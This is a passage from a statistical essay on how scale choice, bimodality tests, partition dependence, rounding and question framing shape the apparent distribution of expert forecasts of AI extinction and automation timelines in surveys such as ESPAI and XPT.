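A logarithm of the probability stretches only the low end of the scale, whereas log-odds stretch both ends. On the blogger's scale, 90% and 99% are 0.04 steps apart, while 1% and 10% are a full step apart. In log-odds, both pairs are 2.4 units apart. Answers clustered near 100% can therefore form a narrow peak on a chart like the blogger's but spread out in log-odds.

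Answers of exactly zero cannot be plotted on either scale, because zero has no logarithm. Seven of the 163 tournament forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. The blogger plotted the zeros as one in a quadrillion and left them out when calculating standard deviations, which probably makes the reported spread too small. Another analyst left them out of every average, arguing that nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive, and supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk.

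Where zeros are placed on a logarithmic scale affects the average and can change the number of peaks. With six zeros among 88 answers, plotting them at one in a billion instead of one in a quadrillion would raise the average logarithm by 0.4, which makes the geometric mean about 2.6 times as high. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout, counts a distribution as one-peaked even if many answers are exactly equal, provided they lie at the peak of all the others. On a percentage scale, the zeros sit at the edge of a distribution that is already highest near zero, but on a logarithmic scale they form a separate peak far to the left, at a position the analyst picked.

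### Statistical tests for two peaks

Formal tests can replace judgment by eye, but the analyst still has to choose a scale. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) describes the best-known test. It uses the cumulative curve of the answers, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. For a one-peaked distribution, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the one-peaked curve that fits the data most closely, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Analysts judge whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution, which for large samples is the one-peaked shape most likely to produce large dips by chance.

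That makes the dip test cautious. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several measures to the activity of 22,283 genes. The dip test rejected a single peak for eight of them. If every gene had followed a flat distribution, the test would have rejected a single peak for about 1,100 by chance at the 5% level used. On another measure, the bimodality index, 1,596 of the same genes scored above the recommended cut-off.

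The dip test also misses real peaks. Two equal bell curves combined have two peaks when their centers are just over two standard deviations apart, but in simulations with 31,000 data points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test reliably detected them only when the centers were about 2.4 or 2.5 standard deviations apart. Forecasting panels are far smaller, and the test can miss even wider gaps in small samples. Maechler's *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the documentation for a widely available dip test program, gives an example with 50 points from each of two bell curves three standard deviations apart and notes that the result is usually not significant.

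If 50 people gave forecasts around 5% and another 50 around 51%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds within each group, the dip test would usually fail to find two peaks. The XPT had 29 AI experts, so a non-significant dip in their answers is almost no evidence of whether they form two groups.

The bimodality coefficient is simpler to calculate. It uses the number of answers n, their skewness (how lopsided they are) and their excess kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve's):

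BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

A flat distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.555, on the bimodality coefficient, and analysts take higher scores as a sign of two peaks. But Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) show in *Good things peak in pairs* that a lopsided sample with one obvious peak can score higher than a sample with two. They add that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test.

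Forecasts of extinction are lopsided when plotted in percent. An exponential curve, which is highest at zero and falls steadily, has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. In a large sample it scores (4 + 1)/(6 + 3), which is 5/9 again. Answers that cluster even more sharply near zero can exceed the benchmark without having a second peak.

Another approach is to fit one bell curve to the data, then a mixture of two, and test whether the mixture improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. Frankland and Zumbo (2023), in *Quantifying Bimodality Part 2*, developed a version of this test that compares a single bell curve with a mixture restricted to having two peaks. The restriction is important because a mixture of two overlapping bell curves can have just one peak and still fit lopsided data better than a single bell curve does, in which case the better fit is no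 evidence of two camps.

*Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compared all three approaches in simulations. According to Pfister and colleagues, the dip test performed best overall, but neither it nor the coefficient was perfect. They therefore advise using both and trusting the result mainly when the two agree.

Even when these methods all give the same result on one scale, they may not give it on another. Moving from percent to log-odds keeps the answers in the same order but changes the distances between them, and all the methods depend on those distances. Take a large group whose answers form a bell curve in log-odds with m = 0 and s = 5. Its bimodality coefficient is 0.33 in log-odds, well below the benchmark, and 0.81 in percent, well above it. The dip test's result would also change, and mixture modeling would select one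 component in log-odds and two in percent. Analysts therefore have to choose a scale before they run a test, for a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

### Choosing a scale

Percent is the natural scale for expected losses, because the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 8 billion, raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 2% adds 80 million expected deaths, and so does raising it from 50% to 51%.

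Log-odds can badly mislead about how much forecasts differ in expected deaths. In log-odds, 0.0001% is as far from 0.001% as 50% is from 91%, since both steps multiply the odds by about ten. But the first step adds 72,000 expected deaths and the second adds more than 3 billion. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention can ignore most of the eleven orders of magnitude among the superforecasters, but not the difference between 0.001% and 1%, which an ordinary histogram also hides. Small probabilities matter in everyday risks too. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude. Most of them would look like zero in percent.

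The mean of a group's probabilities, which feeds into expected losses, can be far from its middle answer. For the hump that the poll's reader proposed, the median is about 8% and the mean about 32%, because the people near certainty pull it up. (No simple formula gives this mean. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, call the distribution poorly studied and offer a fast approximation.)

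Log-odds are the better scale for showing the weight of evidence. Suppose three forecasters learn something that is ten times more probable if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. The one at 50% should move to 91%, the one at 1% to 9%, and the one at 0.0001% to 0.001%. These changes look very different in percent, but in log-odds each forecaster moves by 2.3 and the distances between them stay the same. The distance between two forecasters in log-odds therefore measures how much evidence it would take to bring one to the other's view.

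There is also some evidence that people distort probabilities in a regular way on the log-odds scale. *Dissecting Bayes* describes an experiment in which participants judged probabilities from samples of points and systematically overestimated small and medium ones. It models a person's estimate, in log-odds, as a weighted average of the correct value and a fixed reference point. If forecasters distorted their beliefs in a similar way when reporting them, their answers would still form one bell curve in log-odds, but a narrower one. With a weight of 0.6 on the true belief, a spread of s = 2 would shrink to 1.2. For a group centered on 50%, that would turn two peaks in percent into one without any change in belief. Judging samples of points is very different from forecasting extinction, so the size of any such effect in AI surveys is unknown.

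Log-odds are the fairer scale for judging whether experts reason in different ways, because ordinary disagreements about evidence add up to a single hump on that scale. Two real camps can still show up. If half of a group answered around 5% and half around 95%, the centers of the two camps would be 5.9 units apart in log-odds, and the gap would be visible on both the probability and log-odds scales as long as the standard deviation within each camp was well below 2.9. Finding such a gap would require individual answers from a large sample, given as numbers rather than ticked boxes.

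## How dividing outcomes into categories shapes the answer

Ticked boxes hide differences between answers, but the way a form divides up the possible outcomes can also change the answers themselves. People who divide 100% among five outcomes often give one of them a different probability than they would if the form listed only two or three. Psychologists call this partition dependence. It can create a second peak in a forecast or hide one.

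### Experiments on partition dependence

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description of an outcome usually brings more support for it to mind. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death has a natural cause at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The same should hold for AI, with "a catastrophe" getting a lower number than the sum of separate numbers for a war, an engineered virus, a takeover and any other catastrophe.

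In a review of this research, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe an earlier experiment in which experimenters asked novices and experts why a car might fail to start. When the experimenters removed causes such as a dead battery from the list, all the probability assigned to those causes should have moved to "all other causes." Only some of it did, and the rest went to the causes still on the list. Most researchers attribute this to memory, since people overlook causes that nobody mentions.

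Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. In one test, people judged the chance that *Business Week* would next rank some school other than Wharton as the best business school. Their answers rose when Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford each had a separate line. Naming these schools within the description reminded people of the candidates but did not raise their answers, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

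Wording alone can suggest a set of categories. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked students how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two outcomes, yes and no. They asked other students how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were 30% and 15%. An equal split among seven days would give Sunday 14%. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this and other items with 603 Americans online. The table gives the median answers.

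| Event | Two outcomes suggested, 2003 | More suggested, 2003 | Two outcomes suggested, 2025 | More suggested, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 30% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 69% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 40% | 23% | 70% | 50% |

Five days out of seven is 71%, so for the weekday item, the wording that suggests more outcomes should raise the answer, and it did. (In 2003 the difference was clearer in the means, at 61% and 72%.) This rules out the simpler explanation that such wording makes everything sound less likely.

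Most of the effects were smaller in 2025, and two disappeared. One was in a question about which of 30 large companies would have the best day on the stock market. The other was in a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company came first. In 2003, 23% took the gamble with the two-outcome wording and 11% with the other. In 2025, the shares were 21% and 24%. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as mixed. A hint in the wording seems to influence answers fairly weakly.

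The categories listed on a form affect experts' probability estimates too. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study such judgments, how large the society would be in five years. Half of them saw five ranges, with only the top one above 1,000 members. The other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

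Knowing more about the subject reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Business students estimated the probabilities of where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year, using four categories, of which either one or three covered "4,000 or below". For the Jakarta index, which most knew nothing about, the median probability for that range was 25% with one category and 75% with three, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four categories would give. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the medians were 25% and 50%.

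Financial incentives don't remove the effect of categories either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) studied prediction markets, where people trade bets and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In a laboratory experiment with 192 traders, described by The Journalist's Resource, a single bet that the temperature in Münster would be 20°C or more sold for 71%. When that range was split into two bets, one on 20 to 23.9°C and one on 24°C or more, their prices added up to 85%. In a game with 456 players that ran for several weeks, splitting a range raised its total probability by about 20 points for basketball and 15 for soccer. Prizes for accuracy, such as LEAP's, may therefore not prevent categories from influencing forecasts.

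### The equal-share model

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mix of the person's own judgment and an equal share for each category. With n categories and a weight w on the equal share, this can be written as

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × own judgment

A respondent might think a bad outcome has a 10% chance, but give equal weight to that judgment and to an even split across the categories offered. If "bad" is one of two categories, the stated probability is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%, or 30%. If "bad" is one of five, it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%, even though the respondent's view of the future hasn't changed. With ten categories, the stated probability would equal the respondent's own 10%.

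An outcome that covers several categories gets an equal share for each of them, so we can estimate w from Fox and Clemen's experiments. When an outcome goes from covering one of five categories to covering four, its equal share rises 60 points, from 20% to 80%. The society's members raised their answers by 15 points, a quarter of that.

| Forecast | As one category | As several categories | Implied weight on equal shares |
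|---|---|---|---|
| Society above 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 25% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 50% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 100% |

These weights are rough. Each is calculated from two medians using a formula with two unknowns, which would have fitted almost any pair of answers. But the weights fall as knowledge rises.

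*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people arrive at probabilities, gives a reason for that pattern. It assumes that people call a number of instances to mind and combine them with a starting belief that gives each category an equal share, which it treats as sensible. If the starting belief counts as much as one instance per category, the weight on equal shares is n/(n + N), where n is the number of categories and N is the number of instances. With five categories, someone who calls five instances to mind puts a weight of 50% on equal shares, and someone who calls 15 to mind puts 25% on them. That may be a reasonable way to cope with ignorance, but it still means that two equally informed people who see different forms will give different answers.

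In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found that partition dependence persisted even in a carefully designed questionnaire. They suggest using a model to correct the answers afterward. Clemen and Ulu also offer a correction, with preliminary evidence that it works.

### The five categories in ESPAI

In ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of AI, AI Impacts asked people to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, so an equal share is 20%. In 2023, four of the five averages were between 18% and 29%, which is what a strong pull toward equal shares would produce.

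Roughly equal averages across the five outcomes could also come from disagreement. If a fifth of the respondents were certain of each outcome, every average would be 20%, even though no one had divided their probability equally. Respondents may also be unsure. Giving random halves of the sample different sets of categories, as Fox and Clemen did, would show whether the categories affect the answers.

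The published answers limit how strong the pull toward equal shares can be. Under the formula, someone who puts weight w on equal shares must give each of the five categories at least w × 20%. Half of the respondents gave extremely bad outcomes 5% or less, so their weight was at most 25%. If Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes, the other 36% gave at least one extreme 0%, which the formula allows only if w is zero.

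Suppose the weight were 25% for everyone. Removing it from the 2023 averages gives this:

| Outcome | Average answer | Without the equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 29% | 32% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The peak is still at "on balance good", with no dip in the middle. The formula shrinks a person's own probabilities and then adds the same amount to each category, so categories that started higher stay higher. A person who really expected either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome would therefore still show two peaks across ESPAI's five categories, though flatter ones. The pull toward equal shares could hide such beliefs only in people who rely on them almost entirely, and those people can't have firm beliefs.

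The pull toward equal shares may help explain why ESPAI's averages were higher for extinction or similar disempowerment than for "extremely bad" outcomes. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment has only two outcomes, so the equal share is 50%, compared with 20% when there are five categories. If the equal share has a weight of 25%, someone whose own judgment is 5% would answer 8.75% with five categories and 16.25% with two. ESPAI's averages for 2023 were 9% with five categories and 16.2% on the direct question that had the most respondents.

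The match is less impressive than it looks because the median was 5% on both questions. At a weight of 25%, every answer to the direct question would have been at least 12.5%, so the typical respondent wasn't applying that weight. A minority who had no idea and wrote 50% could have raised the average without moving the median.

### Forms that create or hide peaks

The tendency to give every category an equal share can change the number of peaks when forms divide outcomes differently and the analyst then combines categories. If a form lists three kinds of disaster, one middling outcome and three kinds of triumph, a person who knows nothing gives each category one-seventh. An analyst who groups these answers reports 43% for disaster, 14% for the middle and 43% for triumph, which looks like an all-or-nothing view. If the form instead lists one kind of disaster, five middling outcomes and one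 kind of triumph, the same person's grouped answers are 14%, 71% and 14%.

The choice of categories also affects the answers of people who have views of their own. The next table shows the totals for disaster, the middle and triumph when two forecasters each give half the weight to an equal split across the categories.

| Forecaster's own judgment | Form with most categories at the ends | Form with most categories in the middle |
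|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% (one peak) | 36%, 27%, 36% | 22%, 56%, 22% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% (two peaks) | 44%, 12%, 44% | 30%, 41%, 30% |

Adding categories at the ends creates a false second peak in the one-peaked forecaster's answers, while adding them in the middle hides one of the two-peaked forecaster's real peaks. The false peak appears once the weight on equal shares for every category passes 26%, about the level that the Decision Analysis Society's answers imply. Hiding a real peak takes a weight of more than 38%.

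Three of ESPAI's five categories are in the middle. Adding those three together can hide the second forecaster's two peaks, but only at a weight above 47%, and at least half of the respondents were well below that.

A narrow middle category can create a dip without any bias at all. Divide the range from the worst future to the best into ten equal steps, and let someone's probabilities be 3%, 7%, 11%, 14%, 15%, 15%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 3%. That is a single hump. If "neutral" covers only the two central steps, the answers come to 35% bad, 30% neutral and 35% good. If the form has no neutral category, they come to 50% and 50%, and a forecaster who expects nothing dramatic looks exactly like one who expects heaven or hell. (End categories without an outer limit have a similar effect.)

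### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

Even without categories, people don't use every number between 0 and 100. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) found that most people in a large survey of older Americans gave multiples of five, and gave answers to the nearest percentage point only close to 0% and 100%.

Some people round much more than others, and Manski and Molinari infer how much a person rounds from their answers to many questions. If someone answers only 0%, 50% or 100%, the two researchers interpret a 0% as anything up to 25% and a 50% as anything from 25% to 75%. Suppose a group's beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and everybody rounds this way. A quarter of the group will answer 0%, half will answer 50% and a quarter will answer 100%. A chart of their answers will have three spikes even though their beliefs have no peak.

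Many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, according to the raw responses Adamczewski gives. At least half of the people who typed in a probability that machines would be able to do every occupation within ten years wrote 0%, and at least 15% wrote 0% for fifty years. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople gave 100% for fifty years. A few of these people may have been certain, but many probably meant "very unlikely" or "very likely". A person who rounds to the nearest ten will write 0% for anything below 5%, so the height of the spike at exactly zero is weak evidence of how many people thought the outcome was impossible.

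Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argue in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* that some people answer 50% to mean "I don't know". Everyday speech encourages this, since people often say "it's fifty-fifty" when they have no opinion. The two researchers found more answers of 50% when people had to supply a number themselves than when they could mark a printed scale.

Answers of 50% from people who have no idea could hide a real split. Suppose 30 people believe the risk is around 10%, another 30 believe it is around 90%, and 40 write 50% because they have no idea. A chart with three bars would then have a single peak in the middle, even though nobody believes the risk is around 50%. Readers could also mistake those 40 for people who weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

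AI researchers are used to numbers, so they may be less likely than the public to answer 50% when they mean "I don't know", but it seems likely that some did so on certain survey questions. ESPAI asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is at least as plausible that many respondents had never thought about the argument as that the typical researcher weighed it each time and found it balanced. In the Harvard survey, the median answer was in the 40–60% box, which was also the middle box of seven. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they think the chances are equal or just don't know.

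### Chips, quantiles and structured methods

Forecasting researchers have developed several ways to get a whole distribution from a person. In the chips-and-bins method, a facilitator divides the range of possible values into bins and gives the forecaster chips to stack in them, for example 20 chips that each represent 5%. The forecaster can see the shape as it builds up and can make two peaks as easily as one. But someone has to choose the bins, which again draws forecasters toward giving each bin an equal share, and a forecaster with 5% chips can't express a 1% risk.

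The main alternative is to ask for quantiles. The forecaster names a value that the truth has, say, a 10% chance of falling below, then does the same for 50% and 90%, so there are no bins to fill evenly. But a few quantiles reveal little about the shape of the forecast. Detecting a dip requires finding an interval of low probability density between two of higher density, which takes four known points. Three quantiles bound only two intervals, though sometimes the quantity itself supplies another point. The date of a future event, for example, can't be earlier than today.

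The two methods also produce different spreads. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, found that people who named a 90% range directly made it too narrow, so the truth fell outside far more than one time in ten. People who assigned a probability to every bin of possible values implied wider ranges, which contained the truth more often. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions*, showed people a rapid series of numbers and asked what further numbers from the same source would look like. Those who dropped 100 virtual balls into bins described the source more accurately than those who answered separate questions about averages and quantiles.

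Some of the advantage of bins may come from two errors that offset each other. People tend to be overconfident, and the tendency to give each bin an equal probability spreads their forecasts out. Among forecasters who were already cautious, the same tendency would make the ranges too wide.

Structured methods add rules for working with a group of experts. Three are in wide use:

- **SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, has experts give their own judgments privately, by quantiles or by chips, and then discuss them. The group finally agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
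- **IDEA**, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has experts answer alone, see one another's anonymous answers, talk them over and answer again. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, and then say how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The analyst averages the second set of answers.
- **Cooke's method**, also known as the classical model, includes test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow on those questions get more weight on the rest.

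The choice of elicitation protocol affects what a reader can learn about polarization. SHELF ends with one distribution for the whole group, so a wide compromise can hide two camps unless the analyst also publishes the private judgments. IDEA keeps individual answers from before and after the discussion. The XPT worked in a broadly similar way, so we can tell that its two sides didn't converge.

Cooke's method has the most thorough test of accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, took 33 studies, weighted the experts by their answers to some of the test questions, and checked the results on the others. On an index that rewards both reliability and narrow ranges, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted forecasts had narrower ranges but were somewhat less reliable. Applying this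 method to long-run AI forecasts would be hard because test questions have to resolve soon, and people who forecast next year well may not forecast 2100 well.

### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

For its questions about timing, ESPAI asked half of the respondents for quantiles, namely the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for three fixed years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is proportional to

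t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The slope of the curve is zero only where (k − 1)/t = 1/θ, which means at t = (k − 1)θ. There is just one such point, so the curve rises to a single peak and falls from there. If k is 1 or less, it falls from the start. No choice of k and θ gives two peaks.

A respondent who believes that full automation will come either soon or much later might give it a 30% chance within 10 years, 32% within 20 and 90% within 50. These three answers can't come from a one-peaked forecast, because the average chance per year falls from 3% in the first decade to 0.2% in the second, then rises to 1.9% over the following thirty years. The closest gamma curve, by the measure of fit that Grace and colleagues used, gives roughly 20%, 43% and 84%. It puts 23% in the second decade instead of the respondent's 2%, and it peaks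 about ten years from now, at the start of the decade that the respondent had almost ruled out.

The gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, and a respondent gives three points, so the curve usually has to miss at least one of them. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. He traces this to the measure of fit, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, although the miss at 99% changes the odds far more. A measure based on logarithms avoids the worst errors, but the fitted curve still can't have a second peak.

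Curve fitting can remove peaks from individual forecasts and still sharpen the peaks in a chart of the whole group. When the fitted curve changes someone's forecast from 90% to 99.98%, it moves that person into the cluster near certainty.

Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the group forecast barely changed. About half of the gamma fits were already acceptable or better, and errors in the others may have partly cancelled out. Very few researchers may also have given answers with a gap like the one in the example. Adamczewski has published the raw answers, so readers can check this without fitting a curve. Three subtractions and three divisions per respondent would show how many see automation as likely either soon or much later, with little chance in between.

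## Why asking about tasks or occupations, and dates or probabilities, changes the shape

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned the researchers whose curves Adamczewski refitted to different versions of its question. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. It also asked half for probabilities and half for dates. Because the assignment was random, the survey comes close to a direct test of whether two peaks come from the respondents or from the question.

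### Tasks and occupations

In the task version, 1,714 respondents forecast HLMI, and in the occupation version, 774 forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

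The group forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. FAOL also came later in the 2022 forecasts (2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL) and the 2016 forecasts (2061 and 2136), so the
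 gap isn't a fluke of one sample.

The gap is also there in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve or averages the group. Adamczewski gives these medians:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
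| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The two clusters that Adamczewski found for FAOL in 2080 and 2100 are one stage in a sequence. In his histograms for 2040 and 2060, a large majority of answers are near zero, with a thin tail toward high probabilities. For 2500, most respondents are close to certain, with a sizeable tail of lower answers. The HLMI histograms shift similarly from low to high, but without a strongly two-peaked stage.

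### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that equivalent wordings get different answers. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), presents it that way, but describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. Someone given that description could reasonably expect HLMI decades before full automation. ESPAI's actual wording sets a much higher bar, which is why the gap is surprising.

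Another possible cause of the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If the FAOL respondents had the same views as the others but allowed for a disaster that would stop progress, their probability for the next 20 years would be the 30% from the task version multiplied by the chance of no disaster. To get from 30% down to 2%, they would have to think such a disaster 93% likely within 20 years. Hardly anyone believes that, so the difference in wording can explain only a small part of the gap.

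Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. From testing the survey, Grace and colleagues think people may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. AI Impacts asked the FAOL respondents to name an existing job that would be among the last to become automatable, which provides a partial check. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents were evidently thinking of something other than manual skill, although "healthcare" includes surgeons.

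Some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. That would make the average date later and would also change the shape of the forecasts. If half of a group answers about when machines could do every job and half about when employers will use them, the dates will spread out even if everyone agrees about the technology.

The order of the questions could matter too. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of the hard job they had named themselves. They had therefore just been thinking about the most difficult case, while HLMI respondents could answer from a general impression of AI progress. If this explains the later FAOL date, that date may be closer to what researchers believe once they think it through. But the date they gave for the hardest job may also have anchored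 their answers. Asking half of the FAOL respondents the question without the earlier jobs would show how much the order matters.

Adamczewski treats the two versions as framings of one question and combines them with equal weight. The middle half of the resulting forecasts for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%, but some of that range only reflects which question people got. He acknowledges that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, since the answers depend so much on the framing. He combines the versions for a practical reason, which is that a single headline figure will circulate anyway. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

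### Dates and probabilities

The second experiment compared the two answer formats, with each person giving either probabilities or dates throughout. Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years for people who gave probabilities and within 17 years for people who gave dates.

The effect extends beyond HLMI. ESPAI respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later. Grace and colleagues found that the probability format produced later forecasts in all three rounds, but they don't know which format is more accurate.

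Asking for dates may produce earlier forecasts partly because a question about the year of a 90% chance assumes there is such a year. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every job has no such year to give. Some respondents apparently typed enormous numbers instead, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Others may have named an ordinary date anyway. A pull toward equal shares can't explain the difference, because with a yes-or-no event it would raise small probabilities toward 50% and make the probability format's forecasts earlier.

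### Two peaks from disagreement about dates

Whether a question asks for a date or a probability also affects the shape of the chart. A date has no upper limit, so the answers usually form one hump with a long tail toward the far future. A probability for a fixed year must fall between 0% and 100%, and answers can pile up at both ends.

Take a large group that disagrees only about timing. Each person has a median date M, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. These medians form a bell curve centered on some year t, with a standard deviation of 40 years. Each person is also unsure, and their own uncertainty is a bell curve around M with a standard deviation of 10 years. If Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, a person's probability that the event happens by year t is

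p = Φ((t − M)/10)

The probability a person gives for date t is below 10% when their median M is more than 12.8 years after t, because each person's bell curve has a standard deviation of 10 years and 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its center. Medians across the group have a standard deviation of 40 years, so 12.8 years is only 0.32 standard deviations, and 37% of people have medians more than 12.8 years after t. By symmetry, another 37% give more than 90%, and only 25% are in between.

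A chart of the group's dates would show a single hump, while a chart of the same people's probabilities for year t shows two tall peaks, even though the group isn't divided into camps. Two people with medians 13 years before and 13 years after t are closer together than most pairs in the group, but the first gives a probability of about 90% and the second about 10%.

The result depends on r, the spread of people's medians divided by the spread of each person's own uncertainty. In the example, r is 4. The density of answers at probability p is

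f(p) = (1/r) × exp((1 − 1/r²) × x²/2), where x = Φ⁻¹(p)

Here x is zero at p = 50% and grows in magnitude toward either end. If r is above 1, the density is lowest at 50% and rises toward 0% and 100%. If r is 1, the answers are spread evenly. If r is below 1, the density has one peak, at 50%.

| Disagreement about dates (SD) | Each person's own uncertainty (SD) | Under 10% | 10% to 90% | Over 90% |
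|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 40 years | 10 years | 37% | 25% | 37% |

The shape also depends on the year asked about. In the last row's group, 75% answer below 10% and 9% answer above 90% for a date 40 years before t. For a date 40 years after t, the two shares swap. As the date gets later, the answers go from a big low cluster with a thin tail, to two clusters, to a big high cluster with a thin tail. The FAOL histograms follow the same sequence.

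ESPAI's raw answers give a rough estimate of r. Among respondents who gave dates for FAOL, the middle 70% put the 50% date between 20 and 200 years away, a factor of ten. The typical individual's range was much narrower, from a median of 40 years for a 10% chance to a median of 100 years for a 90% chance, a factor of 2.5. For HLMI, the middle 70% of the 50% dates ran from 7 to 50 years, a factor of about seven, while the typical individual's range was 5 to 50 years, a factor of ten.

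Factors suit waiting times, so it makes sense to measure both spreads on a logarithmic scale. The middle 70% of a bell curve covers 2.07 standard deviations, and the range from 10% to 90% covers 2.56. That makes r about 3.1 for FAOL and 1.1 for HLMI. For the year in the middle of the group's forecasts, the formula then gives these shares:

| Forecast | Under 10% | 10% to 90% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
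| FAOL (r = 3.1) | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| HLMI (r = 1.1) | 11% | 78% | 11% |

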